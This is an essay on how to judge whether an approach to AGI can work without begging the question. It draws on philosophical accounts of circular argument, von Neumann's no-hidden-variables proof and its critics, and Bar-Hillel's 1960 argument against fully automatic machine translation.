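# How to judge whether an approach to artificial general intelligence can work without assuming the answer

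## What a feasibility claim says and when an argument begs the question

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do the full range of human cognitive work, though definitions differ. Researchers disagree about how to build one, and much of the current debate is about large language models (LLMs), neural networks that engineers train to predict text and then usually train further to follow instructions, reason and use tools. Some people think this approach cannot lead to AGI, and others think it must. Both groups are making feasibility claims. A feasibility claim is a claim that a specified approach can, or cannot, reach a specified target with given resources in a given time. An impossibility argument is an argument that the approach cannot reach the target, whether it is based on proof, analogy or observed failures.

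People argued that artificial general intelligence was impossible long before chatbots, and a fair number of these arguments beg the question, meaning they rest on a premise that supports the conclusion only if one has already accepted it. This flaw is hard to spot because the argument can still be logically valid.

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists the slogan that LLMs are "just next-token predictors" as the first misconception.

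1. Language models only predict text.
2. Predicting text is not thinking.
3. So language models cannot come to think.

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are. Whether this one is valid depends on how we read the second line. On a weak reading, it means that predicting text and thinking are different things. Few people would object to that, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Answering an exam question is different from understanding chemistry, yet a student may answer the question by understanding chemistry. On a strong reading, the line means that nothing that only predicts text ever thinks, which makes the argument valid. If predicting text is all a language model will ever do, and nothing that only predicts text thinks, then no language model will ever think. The same reasoning shows that no whale is a fish, since all whales are mammals and no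 mammal is a fish.

So the weak reading is the one that sounds obvious, and the strong reading is the one the argument needs.

The word "only" in the first premise is debatable, but most people in the dispute will accept the premise in some sense, since an LLM takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. They disagree mainly about the second premise. Anyone who suspects that LLMs might come to think also suspects that predicting text well enough might involve thinking.

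### The four parts of a feasibility claim

"LLMs will never get us to AGI" does not precisely specify the approach, target, resources or time, and people who argue over it have often made different assumptions about them.

An approach can mean the objective on which developers first train a model or the system they eventually put into use, and Lin separates the two. By the time the system is in use, developers have usually trained the model further and connected it to tools, stored documents and a loop that feeds the results of its actions back to it. One of Lin's examples, GeneGPT, gives a language model access to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test on which models without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44, although the underlying predictor had not changed. The way people work with a model can also affect the results. In a 2024 trial that Lin reports, doctors with access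 to GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors with conventional resources, a gap that could have been due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, the doctor and the model assessed each case separately before the model combined their assessments. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

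Good evidence against the approach "next-token prediction on a large body of text, with nothing added" may have little bearing on a system with tools. Likewise, if a system multiplies correctly by calling a calculator, that does not show that its language model can multiply.

Changing the target changes the claim just as much. The opening argument is about thinking, while the definition of AGI above is about work. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that humans have. If "thinking" means the experiential kind, a system might conceivably do all the work in the definition without it. The opening argument could then be sound but have no bearing on whether AGI is feasible.

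Even with the target fixed as work, somebody has to choose which work. A result from January 2026 makes this precise. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, writes the statement that a system $A$ is an AGI as

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid T, \mu, \Pi, B)$$

Here $T$ is a family of tasks and $\mu$ is the mix, meaning the probability with which each task comes up. $\Pi$ measures performance, and $B$ is a budget covering compute, memory, samples, time and the use of tools. A system has to satisfy nine axioms to qualify. The axiom on breadth requires that on a task $\tau$, drawn at random from the mix, the system reaches a threshold score $\theta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$:

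$$P_{\tau \sim \mu}\big(\Pi(\tau, A; B) \ge \theta\big) \ge 1 - \delta$$

Majumdar then proves that changing only the mix of tasks can reverse the verdict. Consider a system that scores higher on one task than on another, as every system of interest does, and suppose the thresholds lie between its two scores. The system passes if all the weight in the mix is on the task it does better, and fails if all the weight is on the other.

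A one-task exam doesn't test generality, so this proof alone is weak evidence that sensible definitions of AGI will conflict. The proof also skips some axioms, including one that requires practice on earlier tasks to improve performance on new ones. No choice of threshold between two scores can guarantee that improvement.

A second result is more useful. If a system passes on any given mix of tasks, moving a share $\eta$ of the weight onto a task that it fails will stop it from counting as general once $\eta$ exceeds $\delta$, the failure rate that the definition tolerates. With a tolerance of 5%, moving 6% of the mix is always enough, and a little over 1% is enough if the system was already failing 4% of the time. Majumdar describes the necessary shifts as arbitrarily small, which overstates the result, because a system that never failed on the original mix still passes after any shift up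 to $\delta$.

Requiring success on every possible mix of tasks does not solve the problem. Majumdar shows that, for a finite set of tasks, the lowest average score across all mixes equals the system's score on its worst task. By that standard no human is generally intelligent either, since everyone is very bad at something (Majumdar's example is large-scale arithmetic). So a forecast such as "AGI by 2030" needs a list of tasks and some idea of how much each one counts. Majumdar holds that without these the forecast has no formal meaning. "Incomplete" seems a fairer word, because most speakers have a rough mix in mind, such as the work that people now do for pay.

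The remaining blanks, resources and time, determine whether a claim is about what is possible in principle, meaning that neither logic nor physics rules it out, or what is feasible in practice, meaning that someone could have the resources. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine, now nicknamed Blockhead, that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table that a team of clever people filled in beforehand. If only two words could sensibly come next at each point in a conversation, a table for conversations of 100 words would need $2^{100}$ entries, or about $10^{30}$. A team that filled in a billion entries a second would take roughly 40 trillion years to finish. This table is possible in principle but not feasible in practice, and real conversations would need a much larger one because they are longer and offer far more than two choices.

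People on both sides switch between the two senses. A sceptic may show that a method is far too expensive today and conclude that it can never work, but high costs today are evidence only that it won't work by, say, 2030. An optimist may show that physics permits a thinking machine and conclude that one will arrive within the decade.

### What each side has to prove

One working design is enough to show that an approach can reach a target. Showing that it cannot requires ruling out every design the claim covers, including those nobody has thought of yet. Decades of failed flying machines did not rule out powered flight, which a single flight in 1903 showed was possible.

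A proof can rule out every design without examining them one at a time. In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that no straightedge-and-compass construction can double a cube, meaning produce the side of a cube with twice the volume of a given one. The proof covers even constructions nobody has tried, because every such construction yields lengths of a certain algebraic kind, and the cube root of two is not of that kind. A good impossibility proof rests on a property that all members of a class share and that excludes the target. It applies only to that class, and doubling the cube is possible with other tools, such as a marked ruler.

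How hard an impossibility claim is to prove depends on its wording. A mathematician might prove that "no network of this size and design can multiply twenty-digit numbers in a single pass", because the claim covers a narrow class of networks. "No neural network will ever think" is harder to prove, because it covers all neural networks and nobody has defined what it means to think.

Optimists as well as sceptics have to argue for their claims, because the asymmetry concerns only how much evidence each claim needs. Walton (2006), in *Epistemic and Dialectical Models of Begging the Question*, describes a rule that goes back to Greek debate: whoever presents an argument has to offer premises that are evidence for the conclusion the other party doubts. Someone who asserts that LLMs will reach AGI therefore has to give such evidence, and the lack of a proof to the contrary is not enough. One working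 design would be enough, but a person making a prediction does not have the design yet.

Saying that an approach must succeed is as sweeping as saying that it cannot, since it requires ruling out every obstacle. A sceptic who says "cannot" also takes on a heavy burden of proof, but can instead make the weaker claim "I have seen no good reason to expect this to work", which needs no theorem.

### Where the fault lies in a question-begging argument

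An argument begs the question, in the older sense of the phrase, when it assumes the point it is supposed to prove. Many English speakers now use the phrase to mean raising a question or dodging one. The older sense comes from Aristotle, who treated arguments partly as moves in an orderly debate. One party had to prove a thesis to another, and begged the question by asking the other to grant the point at issue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* repeats a textbook example from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, in which the premise restates the conclusion: unlimited freedom of speech benefits the state because it serves the community's interest that everyone should be free to speak without limit.

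An argument that begs the question can still be valid. "A, therefore A" is valid, as Walton notes, because its premise can hardly be true while its conclusion is false. *Question-Begging Arguments* (2019) quotes a loose definition on which an argument begs the question if the "conclusion is taken for granted in the premises". Read literally, this would condemn every valid argument, since the premises of a valid argument, taken together, already contain its conclusion. Ritola (2009), in *Two Accounts of Begging the Question*, gives an example: all metal expands when heated, this is a piece of metal, so this piece will expand when heated. The argument is harmless because one can have excellent grounds for the general law, from physics and from other pieces of metal, without having examined this piece.

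So the fault has to lie somewhere other than in the logical form, and philosophers have looked for it in two places.

On the dialectical account, which Walton has developed, whether an argument begs the question depends on the debate it is used in. The argument is supposed to give a particular doubter a reason to accept the conclusion. In Walton's example, Kyle asks Paris to prove that the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand, and Paris replies that the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand, therefore the Bay of Islands is in New Zealand. If Kyle doubted the claim, this gives him no reason to accept it. More generally, an argument begs the question when the doubter could accept some premise only by relying on the conclusion. It isn't enough that the doubter refuses to grant the premise, because then anyone could make any argument question-begging by being stubborn.

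Frank Jackson's account also starts from the purpose of arguing. He wrote about this in a 1984 article, *Petitio and the Purpose of Arguing*, and again in a 1987 book, whose version Davies (2008) explains in detail in *Two Purposes of Arguing and Two Epistemic Projects*. If a speaker only wants to show what the hearer's own beliefs imply, no new evidence is necessary. But if the speaker wants to convince the hearer, offering a premise amounts to letting the hearer borrow the evidence for it. The hearer then comes to believe the premise and, from it, the conclusion. This can fail because evidence supports a premise only against a background of other beliefs, and a hearer who doubts the conclusion may have a background against which the evidence counts for nothing. If that is true of every sane doubter, the argument can't convince doubters, and Jackson says that it begs the question.

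Other philosophers look for the fault in the evidence itself. John Biro holds that an argument begs the question when nobody could justifiably believe one of its premises without first being justified in believing the conclusion, no matter who is arguing with whom. But Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, in a 1999 article that Ritola discusses, holds that an argument begs the question when the arguer's own belief in the premise depends on their belief in the conclusion, or on the reasons for it.

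Ritola compares Biro's and Sinnott-Armstrong's tests for begging the question using the argument "Jones is a man who has never married, therefore Jones is a bachelor". Suppose I decide from Jones's appearance that he is a bachelor, infer that he has never married, forget how I reached that belief, and later offer it as proof that he is a bachelor. My argument is circular, but a clerk who learned from the municipal register that Jones never married can give the same argument without begging the question. Sinnott-Armstrong's test can distinguish these cases, but Biro's cannot, because the words are the same and the premise can be justified independently. Ritola concludes that both tests are worth keeping, but adds that Sinnott-Armstrong's still lacks a clear rule for when a belief depends on the conclusion in a bad way.

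Sgaravatti, in *Petitio Principii*, makes circularity relative to a person's evidence, so an argument may be circular for one person and useful to another. Hazlett (2006), in *Epistemic conceptions of begging the question*, moves furthest from defining the fault by evidence and treats begging the question as a purely practical fault in presenting an argument. On that view, someone can reason properly in private and still be unable to present the reasoning to an opponent without begging the question.

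In arguments about AI, the disagreement is clearest when the whole audience already accepts the conclusion. If the opening argument is presented to people who believe LLMs could never think, they all grant the second premise without asking for proof, and on a purely dialectical view nothing is wrong. On Biro's view, their agreement is irrelevant, and the argument is empty if the only grounds for the premise depend on the conclusion. Biro's view seems the better guide here, since people who share a conclusion easily agree on premises that support it. But Jackson and Walton are right that an argument has to be able to persuade a doubter. A workable standard draws on both views and requires a premise to have independent support, meaning evidence that someone who doubts the conclusion could also accept.

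Ritola gives one more example. A man is convinced that his government follows a certain policy. When a leak suggests otherwise, he infers from his conviction that the leak is false, and he then counts the falsity of such leaks as evidence that the government follows the policy. He grows more certain with each new leak. Someone sure that LLMs cannot think can reason the same way, by dismissing every success as mimicry and later citing the long record of mimicry as evidence. So can someone sure that larger models will fix everything, by dismissing every failure as temporary and citing the record of temporary failures before any of them has been resolved.

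### What would support "predicting text is not thinking"

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. Everyone agrees that murder is wrong. But arguing that capital punishment is wrong because it is murder begs the question, since the dispute is about whether an execution is murder. In the opening argument, "thinking" has the same role as "murder". A speaker who defines it so that no text predictor could qualify has assumed the answer.

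Another common defence of the premise is that an LLM only does statistics, or only multiplies matrices. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call this the Redescription Fallacy. One could argue in the same way that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is a collection of cells firing. A low-level description of a system does not exclude a higher-level one. In their view, such an argument needs evidence that a system of this kind inherently cannot have the capacity in question.

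To provide that evidence, the sceptic first needs a criterion for thinking that people satisfy, that does not mention how the system works, and that both sides accept before anyone looks at the results. Without such a criterion, no finding can count for or against the premise.

Given a criterion, a proof that the architecture cannot do something would help if there were also evidence that thinking requires it. Millière and Buckner doubt that such general facts will usually be enough. They consider architecture, training objective, size and training data relevant, but argue that these often cannot settle the matter because much depends on what a network acquires during training, so one has to study trained models.

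Failures on new problems would support the premise if they persisted as models and training methods changed, and if the tests were not simply built around human habits. In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published SCAN, a test in which a network learns to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions and is then tested on combinations absent from its training data. Early networks did much worse on the new combinations than on the old, which seemed to support a long-standing claim that neural networks cannot systematically recombine what they have learned. Later networks reached good to perfect scores, some with adjusted architectures and some with better training data. The early failures were therefore evidence about the early networks, but not about every possible network.

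Successes need to be interpreted with the same care. Millière and Buckner point out that networks can memorise the labels of millions of examples even when the labels are random and there is no rule to learn. A high score may therefore mean only that the test questions were in the training data.

The remaining evidence is inside the model. Researchers can locate the internal states that represent some piece of information, alter them, and see whether the output changes as it would if the model were using that information to work out its answer. If such experiments kept finding that the model simply retrieved stored answers, the sceptic would have independent support for the second premise, which even a believer in LLMs would have to take seriously. Millière and Buckner treat this possibility, that an LLM is a real-life Blockhead, as the hypothesis to refute. They conclude that LLMs can copy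 long stretches of their training text but can also blend its patterns into new output. That counts against the simplest version of the premise, on which predicting text is only looking things up. It does not show that LLMs think, since a system may do much more than look things up and still not meet whatever criterion the two sides agree on.

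## Von Neumann's 1932 proof that quantum mechanics has no hidden variables

A proof can rule out every design at once, as Wantzel's did for doubling the cube with straightedge and compass. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published what seemed to be a similar proof in physics, and many physicists took it to mean that no future theory could remove chance from quantum mechanics. The mathematics was sound, but the proof relied on a premise that holds within quantum mechanics and need not hold in a rival theory.

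### Could unseen properties fix the results?

Quantum mechanics, the theory physicists use for atoms and smaller things, usually gives only the probability of each possible result of a measurement. A laboratory can prepare and measure two particles in exactly the same way and get different results, and nothing in the theory accounts for the difference. The older theory of gases also uses probabilities, but only because nobody can track so many molecules, each of which has a definite position and speed. Quantum particles may also have unseen properties, called hidden variables, that determine each result in advance.

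If hidden variables exist, particles with the same quantum description can still be in different hidden states, and the hidden state determines the result of each measurement. The quantum probabilities would then reflect the share of particles in each hidden state.

The simplest example is spin, which makes some particles behave like tiny magnets. To measure spin along a direction, a physicist points a magnet that way and sends the particle through its field. The result is always +1 or −1, depending on which way the particle swerves, no matter where the magnet points. A magnet cannot point in two directions at once, so nobody can measure a particle's spin along two directions at the same time.

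### What von Neumann assumed

Mermin and Schack (2018), in *Homer nodded*, sort von Neumann's premises into four. In words:

1. Every physical quantity has an average in any large group of systems, and a quantity that is never negative has no negative average.
2. The average of a sum of quantities is the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the quantities together.
3. Each quantity corresponds to exactly one operator (for spin, a two-by-two table of numbers), and the square or any other function of the quantity corresponds to the same function of the operator.
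4. A sum of quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.

From these von Neumann derived the standard quantum formula for averages,

$$\mathrm{Exp}(R) = \mathrm{Tr}(UR)$$

where $R$ is the operator of the quantity, $U$ is an operator that describes the group of systems, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ means adding up the diagonal entries of the table. The remaining step, which Acuña (2021), in *von Neumann's Theorem Revisited*, sets out in general form, is short. Suppose all the particles in a group are in the same hidden state. Then the probability of getting +1 along any direction must be either 0 or 1. According to the formula, however, this probability varies smoothly as the direction turns, and a number that can only be 0 or 1 cannot vary smoothly without staying constant. So the spin would have to be +1 in every direction or in none. Neither is possible, because a particle with +1 for "up"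 has −1 for "down". No such group can satisfy all four assumptions.

Von Neumann concluded that quantum mechanics "would have to be objectively false" before anyone could describe elementary processes in other than statistical terms.

A simple case shows how much depends on the additivity of averages. Take the spin of one particle along east, north and north-east. In quantum mechanics the north-east operator is the sum of the other two divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Particles in the same hidden state all give the same result, so the average for the group is simply that result. Additivity therefore becomes a demand on the values $v$ that a single particle carries:

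$$v_{\text{north-east}} = \frac{v_{\text{east}} + v_{\text{north}}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The values for east and north are each +1 or −1, so their sum is −2, 0 or 2, and the right-hand side is $-\sqrt{2}$, 0 or $\sqrt{2}$. The left-hand side has to be +1 or −1, so no assignment of values satisfies the equation.

### Hermann's objection

Additivity does hold for quantum averages. If a particle is certain to give +1 along north-east, its average spin along any other direction is the cosine of the angle between that direction and north-east. This average is about 0.71 for both east and north. The two averages add up to about 1.41, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives 1, the correct average for north-east.

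In 1935 the mathematician and philosopher Grete Hermann pointed out that this shows nothing about hidden states. The quantum formula gives averages over all particles with the same quantum description. Someone who believes in hidden variables wants to divide those particles further, by some undiscovered feature, and nobody had shown that averages still add up within the smaller groups. Assuming that they do amounts to assuming that no undiscovered feature affects the results, which is what von Neumann had to prove. "Thus the proof runs in a circle," she wrote, in the translation that Mermin and Schack print.

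Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, reports that Hermann sent an earlier version of her critique to leading physicists in 1933. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, replying on behalf of Niels Bohr, conceded that the mathematics alone could not exclude a deterministic extension of the theory, though he thought physical considerations made one very unlikely. After long discussions with Werner Heisenberg, Hermann came to agree that physicists had no need to look for hidden variables, but she still rejected the proof.

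Few people noticed her essay, which came out in a small philosophical series. A decade later, Whittaker and Bose were still appealing to von Neumann's proof in a debate on determinism, according to *Schrödinger's unpublished hidden-variable model in the 1944-45 debate* (Del Santo, 2026).

### Bohm's theory and Bell's model

*A Suggested Interpretation of the Quantum Theory in Terms of "Hidden" Variables* (Bohm, 1952) gave a working counterexample. In this theory, every particle has a definite position at all times, and a wave guides its motion. The wave, together with the starting positions of the particle and the apparatus, determines the result of each measurement. Nobody can know or control those positions precisely enough to predict the result, and under Bohm's assumptions about them, the theory gives the same probabilities as ordinary quantum mechanics.

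Bohm's theory escapes von Neumann's conclusion, but only by making measurement results depend on the apparatus as well as the particle. In the theory, a particle trapped between two reflecting walls can be at rest, yet a measurement of its momentum will give a large value, because the measurement changes the wave and the wave sets the particle moving. Bohm wrote that von Neumann had considered only "an excessively narrow class" of hidden variables, those that belong to the observed system alone.

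That diagnosis was not quite right. Bell (1966), in *On the Problem of Hidden Variables in Quantum Mechanics*, observed that assuming additivity rules out hidden variables everywhere, including in the apparatus. Without that assumption, the particle itself can have hidden variables, as Bell showed with a model of a single spin. Mermin (1993), in *Hidden Variables and the Two Theorems of John Bell*, gives a simpler version of the model.

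Let $\mathbf{n}$ be an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction along which the particle is certain to give +1. The hidden variable is a second arrow of length 1, $\mathbf{m}$, which points in a random direction for each particle. The spin along any direction $\mathbf{a}$ is +1 if $(\mathbf{m}+\mathbf{n})\cdot\mathbf{a}$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. The component of a random arrow along a fixed direction is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, so the proportion of particles that give +1 is $(1+\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{a})/2$. The average is therefore $\mathbf{n}\cdot\mathbf{a}$, the cosine that quantum mechanics predicts.

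Suppose again that the particles are certain to give +1 along north-east. About 85% of them have +1 for east, and about 85% have +1 for north. None has −1 for both, because that would require $\mathbf{m}$ to be longer than 1. So about 71% have +1 for both, which gives a sum of 2, and about 29% have one +1 and one −1, which gives a sum of 0. Additivity would require every particle to have a sum of 1.41. No particle does, but the average sum is 0.71 × 2, or 1.41, as quantum mechanics predicts.

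Bell's model is the kind of hidden-variable model the proof was supposed to rule out, though it isn't meant as serious physics. Bell attached no physical meaning to the hidden variable and didn't explain how it behaves during a measurement.

Bell also explained why nobody should have expected the individual values to add. Measuring the spin along north-east is a separate experiment that requires a third position of the magnet, and it can't be done by combining the results for east and north. The averages do add, but Bell called this "a quite peculiar property" of quantum states. Hidden states have to reproduce it only when they are averaged over.

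By then Josef Jauch and Constantin Piron had tried, in *Can Hidden Variables be Excluded in Quantum Mechanics* (1963), to answer the charge of circularity. They assumed that if $a$ is certain and $b$ is certain, then "$a$ and $b$" is certain, which looks like plain logic. In quantum mechanics, however, "and" stands for a particular operation on operators. When $a$ is "+1 along east" and $b$ is "+1 along north", the operation yields a proposition that is never true. Quantum states satisfy the premise only because none of them makes both results certain. In a hidden-variable theory, some states would make both certain, so Bell could raise the same objection again.

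### Did von Neumann claim as much as his critics say?

Bell later called the proof silly in a magazine interview, and Mermin independently chose the same word. Bub (2010), in *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof*, and Dieks think this is unfair. They read additivity as a definition. Von Neumann knew that the meaning of a sum is unclear when nobody can measure its parts together. For example, an electron's energy in an atom is the sum of a term that depends on momentum and a term that depends on position, but physicists find the energy from the frequencies of the light the atom emits, without measuring either term. So von Neumann defined a sum as the quantity whose average is always the sum of its parts' averages.

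A definition cannot be false, so the proof shows that any hidden-variable theory has to break the link between quantities and operators, as Bohm's theory does. Dieks also quotes passages where von Neumann allows that quantum mechanics might be wrong and calls it an exaggeration to say that causality is finished. But in the same passage, von Neumann maintains that there is at present no reason and no excuse for speaking of causality in nature.

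Mermin and Schack reply that von Neumann's assumptions already contain another definition, in which the sum of two quantities is whatever quantity corresponds to the sum of their operators. Under this definition, additivity is a substantive claim, which can fail for hidden states without changing anything in ordinary quantum mechanics. They argue that von Neumann blamed the link between quantities and operators and overlooked that he could give up additivity instead. Acuña has since sided with Bub and Dieks.

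Both sides accept the calculation and agree that Bohm's theory is consistent. Dieks makes the better case about von Neumann's tone, since the caveats are in the book. But treating additivity as a definition doesn't establish the stronger claim that physicists drew from the proof. That claim then depends on the assumption that the quantity so defined is the one the north-east magnet measures. The evidence for this assumption also consists of quantum averages, which Bell's model reproduces without the assumption.

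A better defence would justify additivity from outside quantum mechanics. *On the Unconditional Validity of J. von Neumann's Proof* (2021) attempts this by arguing that the conservation laws require additivity. This is at least the right kind of argument, because a believer in hidden variables can accept those laws. But Bell's model gives the correct statistics for every measurement of a single spin, so any violation of the laws in his model would have to involve values that nobody can measure together.

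### Checking for borrowed premises

The case suggests checking any impossibility argument for a premise that is known to hold within the accepted theory but has also been imposed on the rivals the argument is meant to exclude. This means asking what evidence supports the premise, and whether a rival could fit all of that evidence without obeying the premise.

Some premises borrowed from quantum mechanics are acceptable. One is that a spin measurement gives only +1 or −1, because people observe those results and every rival theory has to respect them. Additivity for each hidden state is not acceptable, because the observations support additivity only for averages. Hermann could see this without having a rival theory to offer. In an argument about AI, the accepted theory may be an account of how present systems work, and the check is whether the argument assumes that all future systems will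 work the same way.

### Why later theorems have lasted

Physicists still prove theorems against hidden variables, and the better theorems need weaker assumptions. One that Bell proved in the 1966 paper, and that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker found independently, requires hidden values to obey quantum relations only among quantities that can be measured together. Mermin has a version that takes a few lines. He arranges nine quantities belonging to a pair of spins, each with the value +1 or −1, in a three-by-three grid. A physicist can measure the three quantities in any one row or column together. In quantum mechanics the three results always multiply to +1 in each row and in the first two columns, and to −1 in the last column. Fixed values cannot meet all these conditions, because multiplying the rows together makes the product of all nine values +1, and multiplying the columns together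 makes it −1.

This argument also assumes something that a rival can reject, namely that a quantity has the same value whether one measures it with the rest of its row or the rest of its column. The two measurements need different apparatus, and Bell pointed out straight away that the result might depend on the apparatus, as it does in Bohm's theory.

Bell's more famous theorem, published in 1964, relies instead on locality, the assumption that the result of a measurement does not depend on which measurement someone chooses to make on a distant particle. This assumption is much harder to give up, because relativity and ordinary experience of cause and effect give even believers in hidden variables reason to accept it. Bell proved that no local hidden-variable theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics, and experiments have since agreed with quantum mechanics.

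Even this does not rule out every hidden-variable theory. *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2025) notes that a local theory may still be possible if one drops the assumption that the hidden variables are statistically independent of the choice of measurement. Bohm's theory instead gives up locality, so a measurement on one particle can instantly disturb another far away, although nobody can use the effect to send a signal.

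## Bar-Hillel's 1960 argument that machines could not translate well unaided

In 1960 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel argued that no machine would ever translate as well as a person without human help. His conclusion was as sweeping as von Neumann's, but he based it on one short English sentence rather than a theorem.

Bar-Hillel began working on machine translation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1951, and a year later he was probably the only person in the world spending more than half his time on it. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), he estimated that by the end of 1958 the field occupied the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers and cost about three million dollars a year. Many of them were aiming for what he called fully automatic high-quality translation, in which a machine translates as well as an average qualified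 translator and nobody corrects its output. He wanted them to give up this goal and build systems in which a human "post-editor" corrects a machine's draft.

### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel made the argument in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his 1960 survey. In his example, a boy called Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The text then says, "The box was in the pen," and John is very happy. Suppose that "pen" can mean only a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every reader picks the enclosure without thinking. A translator has to pick too, because hardly any other language will have one word for both.

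1. To match a qualified human translator, a machine has to choose the right meaning in sentences like this one.
2. The passage doesn't state which meaning is right. Readers choose correctly because they know how big writing pens, toy boxes and playpens usually are.
3. No program can put this knowledge at a computer's disposal.
4. So no computer can match a qualified human translator without help.

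The first step sets a strict standard, because Bar-Hillel admitted that a whole scientific article might contain no such sentence but said that somebody has to check the output as long as they sometimes occur. Yet he also said in the survey that he was comparing averages, since human translators make mistakes too. A machine that occasionally misread "pen" but avoided some common human mistakes could be as good as a human translator on average.

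To support the second step, Bar-Hillel answered a more optimistic argument from Warren Weaver, a director at the Rockefeller Foundation whose memorandum had launched machine translation research in the United States. Weaver wrote in 1949 that the words on either side of an ambiguous word settle its meaning if one looks at enough of them. Bar-Hillel agreed that this is true for intelligent readers, for whom authors write. But Weaver had applied it to computers without giving any reason to think that a computer could use the context as a reader does, and so had assumed the point in dispute.

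Bar-Hillel also gave a pair of sentences that contain exactly the same words, "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A method that considers only which words occur near "pen" must therefore give it the same meaning in both sentences, and will get one of them wrong. This is a small impossibility proof, but it does not apply to methods that take account of word order.

### Why not give the machine an encyclopedia?

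The argument depends on the third step. When Bar-Hillel tried it out on colleagues, they first asked why not build a system that gives the machine the missing knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, which he called "surely utterly chimerical and hardly deserves any further discussion".

Bar-Hillel wrote that people know infinitely many facts, in the sense that anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. Nobody could enter all these facts into a machine. But as he pointed out, people infer such facts when they need them instead of storing them all in memory, so a machine could also use a limited stock of facts and a way of drawing conclusions from them. He accepted that one could envisage this, but objected that nobody had yet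 made a serious proposal for it.

Bar-Hillel had shown that the dictionaries and programs of 1960 did not contain the knowledge needed to translate well, and that no one had a worked-out plan for supplying it. An optimist about machine translation could have checked both points and agreed. They are good evidence that high-quality machine translation was not about to arrive.

Bar-Hillel also made a much stronger claim. He wrote that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to find the right meaning of "pen", and he described his argument in the survey as an almost complete demonstration that the goal was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". Elsewhere he spoke only of the foreseeable future. The evidence independently supports his claim about existing programs. But he offered little against imaginable ones beyond his own failure to imagine one. That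 begs the question, because a person who expected machines to translate well would also have expected them to get the necessary knowledge somehow.

The appendix also extrapolates from a trend of diminishing returns. Bar-Hillel warned that even if a program cut the possible renderings of a 20-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about 80, most of the work would remain, because the last 20% of a problem takes many times the effort of the first 80%. He expected a few percent to stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". Diminishing returns are common in engineering, and they show that a particular method is reaching its limits, but they are no evidence about a different method.

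### Statistics and learning

In *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation* (1951), Bar-Hillel had already written that a machine could resolve ambiguous words by itself only if it had either the frequencies of word pairs, word triples and so on, or a "learning" organ. He set both methods aside for practical reasons. A language such as German has more than a million words in use and probably billions of word pairs, and not even linguists had the frequencies. Work on building learning organs was still rudimentary.

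By 1960 Bar-Hillel had become more hostile to statistics. He thought the enthusiasm for it was left over from the early 1950s, when many people expected the statistical theory of communication to solve most problems of communication, and he complained that researchers were spending valuable time on counts of no evident use. His second objection has aged better. A program that always picked the most frequent translation might be right 95% of the time and write smoothly, so readers would have no way of noticing the other 5%. He wrote that a machine should never make decisions by itself based on frequency alone. This is a good reason to distrust such a program, but it doesn't show that statistics that took in more of the context couldn't make the right choice.

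In the same survey, Bar-Hillel predicted that the group at MIT would have to study learning machines if it kept aiming for full automation. He said that machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would never translate well consistently, which left open whether machines that could learn might do so. Yet two years later, in *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962), he called complete automation "wholly utopian" and described speculation about learning machines for translation as premature at best and wildly reckless at worst. The historian John Hutchins reports in *The precursors and the pioneers* that Bar-Hillel supported this view in lectures in Venice that summer by showing that current experiments with learning machines had failed. Those failures were evidence about the experiments of 1962 rather than about learning machines in general, much as the early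 results on SCAN were evidence about early networks.

Bar-Hillel does not consider in any of these passages that a machine might learn about the world from text. For the sake of argument, he let it use a whole book as context, but only the book it was translating. In other books, people write about lifting toys out of playpens and keeping pens in pockets, so the sizes of things affect which words appear together and in what order. A program that processed enough text could learn this pattern without anyone entering the sizes. Bar-Hillel had classified this knowledge as lying outside language, which may be why he didn't look for it in text.

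Machines could in principle have learned about the world from text, but nobody could have tried this in 1960. The IBM 709, one of the large computers of the time, had a main memory of roughly 150 kilobytes, less than the text of a short novel. Bar-Hillel's argument would have been strong if he had claimed only that such learning was far from feasible in practice.

### From ALPAC to neural networks

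The demonstration had more effect on the public than on researchers. Hutchins reports that groups building rough-and-ready systems carried on because they had never aimed for high quality. He says the more ambitious groups set out to prove Bar-Hillel wrong. Outsiders took the article as proof that machine translation was impossible, and it added to growing disillusionment. By 1964 Victor Yngve, who had taken over the work at MIT from Bar-Hillel, was saying that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and that machines would have to understand what they were translating.

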